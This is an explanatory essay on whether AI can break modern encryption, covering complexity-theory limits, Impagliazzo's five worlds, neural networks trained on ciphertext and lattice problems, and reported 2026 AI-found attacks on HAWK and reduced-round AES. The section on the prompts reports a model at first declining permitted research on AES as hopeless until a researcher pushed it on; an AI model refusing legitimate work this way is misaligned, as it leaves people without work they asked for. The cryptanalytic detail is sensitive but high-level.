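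Researchers are far from a useful lower bound on the work needed to break AES-128, though they have proved exact bounds for a large route-planning problem. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, they proved that his was the shortest. For AES-128, the best published key-recovery attacks take only slightly fewer than 2^128 steps, which gives an upper bound on the work needed. Known lower bounds are tiny by comparison. In 2022, the record for any explicitly described function of n bits was about 3.1n logic gates, or roughly 400 gates for n = 128.

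Extending the black-box theorems will not close this gap. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay described one imaginary black box that would make P equal to NP for any computer connected to it, and another that would make them different, so an argument that holds for every black box cannot settle whether P equals NP. In the 1990s Razborov and Rudich showed that if functions exist that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, as a good cipher requires, then a large family of proof techniques cannot establish the strong lower bounds needed to prove a cipher secure.

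AI systems may be changing what mathematicians can prove in this area. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but with every minus sign in the formula changed to plus. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) additions and multiplications, where Ω hides a constant. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it is far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method takes. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound for n = 1,000 is about 500,000 operations, which is fewer than the table's 1,000,000 entries.

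NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that software had checked Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, but no human mathematician had done so at release. Neither this result nor the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow some search problems must be, settles whether P equals NP. The day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI claimed a lower bound on how much computation matrix multiplication needs. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected this to be much easier than P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that he now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far away. Even that proof would not secure any cipher, because it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, while a cipher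 needs almost every key to be hard to find.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds, none of which anyone had ruled out. To explain them, he imagines that Gauss's schoolteacher wants revenge on his gifted pupil. The teacher looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the teacher can show the class afterwards. The worlds differ in whether he can find one. That depends largely on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert for almost all inputs.

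| World | What is true there | Shared-key ciphers and signatures | Agreeing on a key in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Breakable | Breakable |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | Breakable | Breakable |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but not together with their answers | Breakable | Breakable |
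| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Possible | Impossible |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Possible | Possible |

In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check. Keeping a cipher's design secret would not help, because an attacker could reconstruct the algorithm from a few samples of plaintext and ciphertext. People could prove their identity only by physical means. A one-time pad would still work, as long as a courier delivered the key.

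In Heuristica the teacher might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss a day. This is hardly better for cryptography, since attackers are usually willing to spend far more effort on one message than legitimate users will spend on each one. In Pessiland the teacher can easily stump Gauss, but can't solve the problem himself. Such problems are useless for encryption, because the intended reader must know something that the eavesdropper does not.

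In any of these three worlds, only the practical speed of the attacks limits what AI could do to ciphers with short keys. In Minicrypt, the teacher can finally set a problem that Gauss can't solve, because he can pick an answer first and build the problem from it. AI could eventually break RSA, ML-KEM and any replacements there, while some shared-key ciphers and signature schemes survived. People would then have to exchange keys through a channel they already trusted. In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite student can agree on such a problem while Gauss listens. Some public-key scheme is then secure, though not necessarily one that anyone uses.

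Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, as far as anyone knew, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". He believed that every public-key scheme then known to be secure was a variant of one of three schemes, so fast methods for factoring and discrete logarithms would have broken them all. He overlooked a scheme based on error-correcting codes, which Robert McEliece had devised in 1978 and nobody had broken. Lattices have since given designers another foundation. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July 2026 that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already replacing its public-key schemes. He made exceptions for the cases where AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

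AI could settle the matter more easily in the attacker's favour than in the defender's. One efficient algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would show that we live in Algorithmica. Showing that we live in Cryptomania requires a proof that a particular key-agreement scheme resists every efficient attack. Minicrypt may be the hardest to confirm, because it requires both a proof that some one-way function is secure and a way to break every possible key-agreement scheme. Impagliazzo did not see how one could even start on the second task. He also set aside the exact amount of computation attacks need, so knowing which world we live in would not determine the security level of AES-128.

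Many of the benefits he expected from Algorithmica, such as computers that learn tasks from examples and find proofs, now seem to be arriving anyway. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, uses the name "Optiland" for a world where AI provides most of what P = NP promised while codes stay unbroken. So an AI model's success at mathematics or programming is weak evidence that we live in one of the worlds without cryptography. Secure cryptography would also limit AI, because if one-way functions exist, there are patterns that no efficient learning method can pick up, however much data it gets. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes five "learning paradises", hypothetical worlds in which very general kinds of learning are easy, and shows that secure cryptography rules out all of them.

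## Whether a trained network can read patterns in ciphertext

A large enough neural network trained on encrypted data will generally learn to read it if the cipher is one that people once worked by hand. To claim the same of a modern cipher is to claim that the cipher is already broken. People often make the claim about encryption in general, because neural networks find patterns in images and speech, but this overlooks the limits on learning described above.

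### Ciphers that leak letter statistics

Counting letters is enough to solve a newspaper cryptogram, but homophonic ciphers make this harder by giving each common letter several interchangeable symbols. Some statistical patterns remain, because the order of the symbols still reflects which letters tend to follow which.

In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène de Beauharnais used such a cipher to tell Marshal Marmont where the French and allied armies stood. The letter was on a list of unsolved ciphers until September 2026, when the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra one prompt and a low-resolution scan. The model took about six hours to decipher it, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. It transcribed about 1,300 marks (155 different signs) and found a partial key online that nobody had connected with this letter. The key covered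 33 of the signs and about a third of the text. The model used its own simulated-annealing solver for the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*. Such a solver starts with a guessed key, changes it at random and usually keeps the changes that make the result look more like French. Five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once, as The News' *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* notes.

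Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains the list, confirmed the solution. It also matches a surviving letter in which Napoleon told Eugène what to write. The AI mostly saved time. Church told Live Science that cryptographers could easily have solved the cipher if they had put in the effort, and TechRadar's *AI keeps breaking old encryption mysteries* suggests that it might have taken them weeks.

Simulated annealing works on this letter because a partly correct key gives partly readable French, which the program can use to measure its progress. AES gives no such signal, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts a block to noise, just as a completely wrong key does.

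Slightly older language models did much worse at decrypting hand ciphers from the prompt alone. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted 501 texts in nine ways and gave them to seven models, most of them from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 98% of the texts exactly when the cipher moved each letter three places along the alphabet (Caesar), 92% when it reversed the alphabet (Atbash) and 96% in Morse code. GPT-4o decrypted 66%, 12% and 81%, respectively. Without worked examples, no model decrypted more than 1% of the texts in the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters by amounts that depend on a repeating keyword.

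The models also scored at or near zero on AES and RSA, but this is poor evidence that those schemes are strong. The same models failed on the rail fence cipher, which only rearranges the letters by writing the message in a zigzag over three rows and reading off each row. The RSA in the test used the modulus 3,233, which a person can factor by hand into 53 × 61. It also encrypted each character separately, so every space became 1992 and every "e" became 1313, which makes it no harder to solve than a newspaper cryptogram. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the models could decrypt only codes that were common in their training data. To judge whether a better model could decrypt AES, we need an argument about AES itself.

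### Why a useful pattern would be a break

Cryptographers design modern ciphers to produce pseudorandom output. Suppose someone tosses a coin and, depending on the result, hands over either encrypted data or random bits of the same length. A random guess about which it is will be right half the time. The output is pseudorandom if no feasible test does noticeably better than that without the key. A test that does is a distinguishing attack, one of the weaker breaks described earlier.

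A neural network is a program, so it counts as a test. If a network could identify from a ciphertext whether the message was "yes" or "no" with 60% accuracy, a tester could use it in a distinguishing attack. The tester submits 1,000 messages, each a random "yes" or "no", and runs the network on the replies. If a cipher produced the replies, the network should be right about 600 times. If the replies are random bits, they contain no information about the messages, and the network should be right about 500 times, give or take 16, so the tester can easily distinguish the two cases. The same method works for anything else the network could learn about the plaintext, so a network that found usable patterns in AES ciphertext would show that AES is not pseudorandom. Nobody has proved that AES is pseudorandom, but anyone who predicts such a network is predicting a break of AES, and the fact that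 networks are generally good at finding patterns is little evidence for that.

Attempts to train networks to read patterns in ciphertext have failed so far. *SoK*, a 2024 survey by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, describes a 2012 experiment by Chou and others in which machine learning could neither extract useful information from modern ciphertexts nor distinguish them from random data. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) likewise reports only failures against ciphers in real use. These results assume the cipher is used properly. If software encrypts every block separately with the same key, for example, identical blocks of plaintext produce identical blocks of ciphertext, which a network or a person can spot. Encryption also does little to hide the length and timing of messages, and networks can often use these to work out which website someone is visiting.

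The boldest version of the popular claim is in *AI Brute Force Cryptanalysis* (2026), a preprint by Gideon Samid that has not been peer-reviewed. Samid argues that no amount of mathematical complexity will protect a ciphertext: "No matter how hidden the pattern, AI will discern it." He expects post-quantum schemes to fail too. He proposes adding large amounts of random, meaningless data to mislead the AI.

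Samid is right that ciphertext made with a short key contains a pattern, and that enough randomness would remove it, as in the one-time pad, but there may be no feasible way to find the pattern. Samid compares decryption with chess, translation and driving, where AI already does well. In those tasks, slightly better play or translation gets slightly better results, so training can improve a network step by step. With a good cipher, a nearly correct attempt does almost no better than a random one, so a network has little to learn from.

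A network that can decrypt exists, because decryption with a fixed key is a short calculation that a network's weights could encode. The difficulty is finding those weights from examples. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that, for some functions, this is as hard as breaking a cryptographic scheme. Anyone with an RSA public key can make unlimited training examples by encrypting chosen numbers and pairing each ciphertext with the last bit of its plaintext. If an efficient learning method could then predict that bit for new ciphertexts even slightly better than chance, an attacker could use it to decrypt RSA. So if RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn the function, whatever kind of model it trains. A network with only a few layers can compute some of these hard-to-learn functions.

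The result is asymptotic and depends on the hardness assumption. Training on more ciphertext does not get around that assumption, but AI could still disprove it by finding a structural attack, perhaps through models that reason about a scheme's design.

### Networks trained on weakened ciphers

Reduced-round ciphers do leave patterns, and networks have found some that people had missed. The best-known case is from 2019, when the cryptographer Aron Gohr attacked Speck32/64, a small cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. It has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds.

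Gohr started from differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads. His plaintexts differed in a single bit. After a few rounds, some differences between the ciphertexts are more common than others. Gohr trained a network on ten million ciphertext pairs, about half from such plaintexts and half random, to tell the two kinds apart. He compared the network with a full table of how likely each output difference is, which he could compute only because the blocks are so short.

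*A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) then studied what the network had learned and built a distinguisher that nearly matched it without machine learning. The table shows how often each method classified a pair correctly, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Table of differences | Gohr's network | Benamira and colleagues' method |
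|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | not reported |

A distinguisher can also help recover the key. The attacker guesses the key material for the last round, undoes that round and checks whether the resulting pairs look like real ones. Using his network, Gohr recovered keys from 11 rounds in an estimated 2^38 steps, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack. This was an advance in cryptanalysis, though the pattern had almost vanished by the eighth round.

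The network's advantage has an ordinary explanation. Benamira and colleagues found that about 88% of real five-round pairs had a particular pattern in 12 bits of their difference two rounds earlier, and that the network classified 99% of these as real. Bao, Lu and colleagues, in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (2023), traced the rest of the advantage to the addition in Speck's last round. How a difference passes through an addition depends on the carries, and so on the numbers being added. The attacker can calculate one of those numbers from the ciphertext without the key. The network uses its actual value, while the table of differences averages over all possible values. When Bao and colleagues hid this information, the network's accuracy on six rounds fell from 79.1% to 75.6%, about the same as the table's.

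The advantage is also specific to some ciphers. According to Bao and colleagues, *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (Gohr, Leander and Neumann, 2022) found no such gain over the table for Simon32/64, a sister cipher of Speck. Even on Speck, the attacks that covered the most rounds in Bao and colleagues' comparison, 15, did not use networks. Those attacks took at least 2^62 steps, compared with the 2^64 needed to try every key. Bao and colleagues' own 14-round attack with a network took only about 2^36 steps, but it needs encryptions under two keys that differ in a known way, and it works for only about one key in four million.

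Gohr's paper started a busy field. In *Survey*, an update of their earlier review, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues counted 238 works that had cited it by February 2025. Many later networks look at several ciphertext pairs at once, which makes them seem better than they are. If a network classifies 60% of single pairs correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine pairs is right about 73% of the time, although the network has learned nothing new. In *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026) therefore argue that researchers should count the ciphertexts each method uses when they compare accuracies.

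Recent follow-ups have extended the method to other small ciphers and reduced the computation it needs. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025) reports the first key recovery with a network against reduced-round Simeck32/64 when the attacker has two related keys. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) restricts the weights of Gohr's network to −1, 0 and 1, which replaces its multiplications with simple logic.

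For cryptanalysts, the most useful result of training a network may be a pattern they can write down. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) examined a network trained on seven rounds of the cipher SKINNY and found that its decisions depended on only a few bits. The paper then gives an explicit rule for eight rounds: for every key, three particular ciphertext bits cancel out when the attacker adds them up over a suitable set of plaintexts. Anyone can use this rule without the network.

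### Networks trained on lattice problems

*SALSA* (2022) applied the same idea to learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving equations that contain small errors. ML-KEM is based on this problem. *SALSA* trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the right-hand side of an equation from its coefficients, using many equations that share one secret. If the network succeeds even partly, the attacker can find out which coefficients affect its predictions, and these correspond to the non-zero parts of the secret.

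SALSA's secrets were binary (each unknown is 0 or 1) and sparse (nearly all are 0). According to the summary in *NoMod* (2025), which proposes a newer attack, SALSA reached at most 128 unknowns, with at most four equal to 1. There are only about 10.7 million ways to place four ones in 128 positions, so an ordinary computer could try them all. SALSA also needed millions of equations, whereas an ML-KEM public key provides only as many equations as there are unknowns.

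A successor called PICANTE handled 350 unknowns, about a tenth of them equal to 1. There are roughly 2^160 such secrets, far too many to try. But the network is only one part of the attack. PICANTE first turns the original equations into a large training set using lattice reduction, a search for short vectors that is the main tool of conventional attacks. A further version, VERDE, extended the method to other kinds of small secret.

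The standard attack, uSVP, builds a lattice whose shortest vector reveals the secret, then uses lattice reduction to find that vector. Several of the published uSVP experiments listed in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) had between 40 and 100 unknowns, fewer than PICANTE's 350, but some of them allowed the unknowns to take any value, so the figures are not directly comparable. *SALSA* did not claim to run faster or to be able to attack real schemes. The only advantage it claimed was that it could handle a smaller modulus than the conventional attacks, because it does not have to find the shortest vector.

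*TAPAS* (2025), which released datasets for training such attacks in October 2025, still targeted sparse secrets. Its baseline tests ran SALSA and a competing attack called Cool and Cruel, which guesses the few parts of the secret that remain hard to recover after lattice reduction and then works out the rest statistically. For these tests, the researchers chose sparse binary secrets that they already knew could be recovered. ML-KEM-768, by contrast, has 768 unknowns between −2 and 2, and on average 480 of them are not zero. The attacks are more relevant to schemes for computing on encrypted data, some of which use sparse secrets to save time.

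## New mathematical attacks found by AI models

A model that reads research papers, reasons about how a scheme works and runs experiments can look for structural attacks, unlike a network trained only on ciphertext. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two, one against the signature candidate HAWK and one against AES reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The HAWK attack recovers working keys for a small version of the scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition the next day. The AES attack speeds up a calculation that is still far too large to carry out.

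### The grid behind HAWK

HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising a simple grid from a distorted description, rather than on the noisy equations behind ML-KEM. In a two-dimensional version, the key's owner picks two points on ordinary graph paper, a = (2, 1) and b = (5, 3), and keeps their coordinates private. Whole-number combinations of these points reach every point of the grid. The public key is the two points' squared distances from the origin, 5 and 34, and their inner product, 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13, which fixes the angle between them. Rotating the paper would leave all three numbers unchanged, so they do not reveal which way the axes point.

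An attacker looks for combinations of a and b that have length 1, because those must lie along the axes. The squared length of 3a − b is 9 × 5 − 6 × 13 + 34 = 1, and 2b −5a also has length 1. Call these two vectors e and f. Then a = 2e + f and b = 5e + 3f, which reveals the private coordinates. *Beyond LWE* (2026) defines the general task, the lattice isomorphism problem, as finding the rotation between two descriptions of a lattice that differ by a rotation and a change of starting vectors.

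Someone who knows the axes can find the grid point nearest to any target by rounding each coordinate. HAWK's signer uses this to sign a message, with a target that depends on the message. HAWK-512 works in 1,024 dimensions and HAWK-1024 in 2,048. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the axes from the public key in that many dimensions.

### The missing symmetry

A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, moves every lattice point onto a lattice point. One example is reflecting graph paper across its first axis, which leaves the points on that axis in place. Those points form a one-dimensional grid, so an attacker who could write this reflection in terms of a and b would have to search only one dimension instead of two.

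In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that a symmetry would also help against the real scheme. An attacker who knew a symmetry beyond the trivial ones that anyone can read off from HAWK's number system could replace the original problem with one of at most half as many dimensions. This would halve HAWK's bits of security. Van Gent and Pulles did not have such a symmetry, so their result did not yet threaten HAWK.

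Mythos Preview found a way to get such a symmetry. HAWK's coordinates are the coefficients of polynomials in a variable ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ reverses the sign of every other coefficient. This moves the grid onto itself, but an attacker who can't see the coordinates can't see what it does to the public key. Anthropic's paper on the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), shows how to build a second lattice from the public key, with n dimensions (512 for HAWK-512), in which a shortest vector gives the missing symmetry. This lattice is almost a square grid, but the spacing between points is √2 times as large on n/2 − 1 of its axes as on the other n/2 + 1. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had already published a method for lattices of nearly this shape that only needs to find shortest vectors in n/2 + 1 dimensions.

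The fastest known methods for finding a shortest vector take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions should roughly halve the exponent. Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, but in its own estimates the exponents fell by 28% to 41%. The last column gives NIST's estimate of the logic gates needed to search for an AES key, the benchmark for the matching security category.

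| Version | Dimensions searched | Cost before | Cost after | NIST benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 | none |
| HAWK-512 | 257 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates | 2^143 gates (AES-128) |
| HAWK-1024 | 513 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates | 2^272 gates (AES-256) |

HAWK-256 is a practice target that HAWK's designers provided for cryptanalysts. Anthropic's program should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes to recover one of its keys on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). At 5 cents per core-hour, that is about $18 per key. The program produces an equivalent 592-byte key, signs a message with it, and confirms that HAWK's reference software accepts the signature. It does not recover the 96-byte seed from which the owner generated the original key.

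The attack is still exponential, so it remains impractical against the larger versions. A machine that evaluated 10^18 logic gates a second would need about 10 million years for HAWK-512 and about 10^29 years for HAWK-1024. But HAWK-512 now falls short of its benchmark by a factor of about 2^35, and a million such machines could recover a HAWK-512 key in about ten years. That margin is too small for a signature standard that people might use for decades.

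Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme on 29 July. They later explained that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive. HAWK's main attraction had been its efficiency. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related lattice scheme that NIST had already selected. Straznickas and Weis point out that it also fails in number systems built on powers of an odd prime. The weakness therefore comes from HAWK's particular number system, and other schemes based on lattice isomorphism may be unaffected.

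### How the model found the HAWK attack

Anthropic ran several copies of the model at once, as agents that could exchange messages, read published papers and use mathematical software. They began by reviewing the literature at length. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until both accepted the attack. Finding the attack, writing the code and checking it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, more than 5,000 times the cost of recovering one HAWK-256 key. The researcher in charge mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use.

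### Trading memory for time

The attack on AES is a meet-in-the-middle attack. Suppose someone encrypts a file twice, using two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 steps. An attacker who knows one block of plaintext can instead encrypt it under every possible first key and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the matching ciphertext under every possible second key and looks up each result. A match probably reveals both keys, and a second known block rules out false matches. This takes only about 2^57 steps, but requires a table with 2^56 entries.

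AES doesn't split so neatly, because every round uses key material derived from the same key. The attack therefore uses a table for the middle rounds. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, recount how this approach developed. The attacker considers 256 inputs to four middle rounds. The inputs differ in only one byte, which takes each of its 256 values once. Reading one byte of each output gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 such sequences, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes of internal state determine the whole sequence. The attacker lists these possible sequences in the table in advance, then guesses just enough of the key to undo the outer rounds. The attacker then checks whether the real ciphertexts give a sequence in the table, which almost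 never happens if the guess is wrong.

A table with 2^200 entries is useless against a 128-bit key, which an attacker could find in 2^128 steps by trying every key. Later researchers made the table smaller by including only inputs that follow a rare pattern of differences. In a 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, it had 2^88 entries. The attack with the smaller table needs so much data because the attacker has to collect plaintexts until some pair follows the pattern. On average, 2^105 plaintexts contain one such pair. The attack succeeds if they contain at least one, which has a probability of about 63%.

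### Removing a guess

In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one of the key bytes the attacker had to guess only changes the order of the sequence. If the table records how often each value occurs and ignores the order, the attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which saves a factor of 256. Mythos Preview found a similar way to avoid guessing a byte at the other end of the table.

This byte has a more complicated effect because it passes through the fixed table that AES uses to replace bytes. The table follows a formula that takes the reciprocal of each byte in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a linear step and adds a constant. Because of this formula, the attacker can rearrange the data so that the unknown byte only multiplies every value by one unknown number and adds another.

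Multiplying a set of numbers by a nonzero constant and adding another constant does not change the ratios of their differences. For example, the differences between 2, 5 and 11 are 3 and 6, so the second is twice the first. Multiplying the numbers by 3 and adding 4 gives 10, 19 and 37, whose differences are 9 and 18, and the ratio is still 2. The model built a fingerprint from such ratios and called it a Möbius bridge, after a class of functions that combine these operations with reciprocals. The attacker can compute the fingerprint for both the table and the real ciphertexts without knowing the byte.

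This reduces the number of candidates from 2^96 to 2^88. However, the attacker doesn't know the order of the values, so the fingerprint has to combine all pairs of them. Calculating it directly takes about 2^19 table lookups per candidate, compared with 1,280 in the 2013 attack, which would make the new attack slower than the old one. The model then found shortcuts that reduced this to 1,690 lookups, making the new attack about 194 times faster than the old one (256 × 1,280/1,690). Further improvements reduce the lookups to about 395 and increase the speedup to about 830 times. Anthropic rounded these speedups to 200 and 800 in its announcement.

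The higher figure depends partly on how the attacks are compared. Nasr and Carlini timed the main components of both attacks on the same machine and projected a gain over the published 2013 attack of a factor of about 360. The gain fell to about 115 when they gave the older attack the same programming improvements.

None of this reduces the data required, which is still 2^105 chosen plaintexts, or about one in every 8 million possible blocks. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that data remains the bottleneck, so the overall complexity of this version has not improved. They also describe a version that balances data, time and memory at about 2^96 each, which makes the largest of the three about 6.5 times lower than in the best earlier attack of this type. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calls the speedup impressive but without practical impact.

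### The prompts

In its first runs, the model refused to work on AES because "there's nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher, not because of safety concerns. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible, don't try, and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its agents' instructions to tell them to look for new ideas, and they found some for six-round AES. The researcher asked why it was not working on seven rounds.

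Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained any mathematics. In them, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for hard results worth publishing. The model found the bridge after three days and several hundred million tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure output). It refined the bridge over the next few days, bringing the total to about a billion tokens.

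Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) is the model's own account of the decisive run, rewritten for clarity. The agent had 30 processor cores and 24 hours to invent an entirely new family of attacks on six-round AES. Its instructions ruled out five known families as the main approach, including those that use large precomputed tables, and suggested nine other directions. Earlier agents had tried about 200 variants of the known attacks without improving on the published ones. The finished attack still belongs to one of the five excluded families, because it uses the new fingerprint in a precomputed table.

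### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also reported preliminary attacks on reduced-round versions of other ciphers. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, or about 17 gigabytes of data, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of Serpent's 32 rounds, where published work had needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions.

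These improvements are much larger than the one on AES, most likely because far fewer people had studied these ciphers at those numbers of rounds. They turn impossible calculations into ones that people can run. By contrast, the model made attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 less than ten times faster. Anthropic had not published the details of any of these results when it announced them, and it was still working out which LEA keys are harder to recover.

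### Checking an attack

Anyone with a suitable server can generate a HAWK-256 key and test whether Anthropic's program recovers it. A successful run confirms that the method works, but not the figures of 2^108 and 2^182 for the larger versions, which depend on a model of how the amount of computation grows. The day after the announcement, The Hacker News found no independent reproduction, though HAWK's designers had already confirmed the attack's main claim.

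The AES attack can't be tested that way, so Nasr and Carlini first ran the whole method on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. They then attacked seven-round AES-128 with two shortcuts. They built the correct table entry and some decoys instead of all 2^88 entries, and they used their knowledge of the key to pick a suitable plaintext instead of collecting 2^105 plaintexts. The shortened attack worked for all 50 keys they tried.

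They also supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof bounds how often wrong guesses match an entry in the table by accident. If wrong guesses produce uniformly random values, the expected number of accidental matches in the whole attack is at most 2^-23, or about one in 8 million. But this bound holds only for the full fingerprint, and the attack stores just the first 13 bytes of each one. With these shorter fingerprints, about one lookup in 2^12 gives a false match, so a further test has to remove roughly 2^76 false matches.

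The assumption about wrong guesses is also unproved. Nasr and Carlini tested it on one key by trying all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct value matched. A machine-checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to judge whether the definitions describe the real cipher and whether the theorem covers the attack as someone would carry it out.

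Human experts also make claims that turn out to be wrong. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. The claim did not cover ML-KEM's parameters, but it cast doubt on the hardness assumption behind ML-KEM. No existing quantum computer could run the algorithm, so specialists could check it only by reading the argument, and many did so immediately. Eight days later Chen withdrew the claim, announcing that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the ninth step that he did not know how to fix.

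Chen's paper got this much attention because so much depended on whether it was correct. If AI models produce hundreds of plausible attacks a year, most will not get eight days of review by the world's best experts. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours on the AES result. Assuming 500 hours at $200 an hour, their time would cost $100,000, about as much as the model did. The quantum attack on lattice variants that Anthropic announced in November also cannot be run today, so it needs the same kind of checking.

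This bottleneck probably protects defenders less than it seems to. An attacker can check a practical attack by trying it on their own key, without understanding why it works. Checking is hard mainly for attacks that nobody has the computing power to run, and those give attackers no immediate help. The exception is an attack that would cost a state hundreds of millions of dollars to run, because a mistake in the analysis could waste that money. Even then, the state could first test the attack on smaller keys, as Anthropic did with HAWK-256.

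### Insight, persistence or recombination

Anthropic concludes that the model can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". But Van Gent told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that, in hindsight, the attack he and Pulles had been working towards lacked only one modest step, which AI helped to find. These views are compatible, because experts also publish results that consist of one missing step. Still, Van Gent's account matters for uplift because it suggests that people would have broken HAWK fairly soon without AI. This weakens the inference drawn earlier from HAWK's two years of expert review.

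Two earlier events had also hinted at where to look. In 2024 Luo and others used a symmetry to break a different assumption behind HAWK, and the designers changed its definition in response. When NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026, it encouraged further study of the lattice isomorphism problem in HAWK's type of number system, as quoted in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also attacked HAWK, by a different mathematical route. So models from more than one company could help find attacks on HAWK, and it had more than one weakness that they could find.

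The Möbius bridge looks more like a new idea, since nobody had published it in the thirteen years after the 2013 attack. But AI seems to have beaten academic researchers to publication by only a day. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves the same attack using the same feature of AES, and the Cryptology ePrint Archive received it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. It uses the cross-ratio, a classical quantity computed from four numbers that does not change when all four are shifted, scaled or replaced by their reciprocals. The paper contains two further techniques, so the researchers had almost certainly been working on it for some time. They note that the mathematics was already well known and that its usefulness for such attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined".

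The HAWK attack is best described as a combination of existing ideas, and the AES attack as the result of persistence, which led to an idea other researchers were also reaching. Neither is good evidence that AI finds attacks people would never have found. The LEA and Serpent results might be, but only because so few people were looking for attacks on those ciphers.

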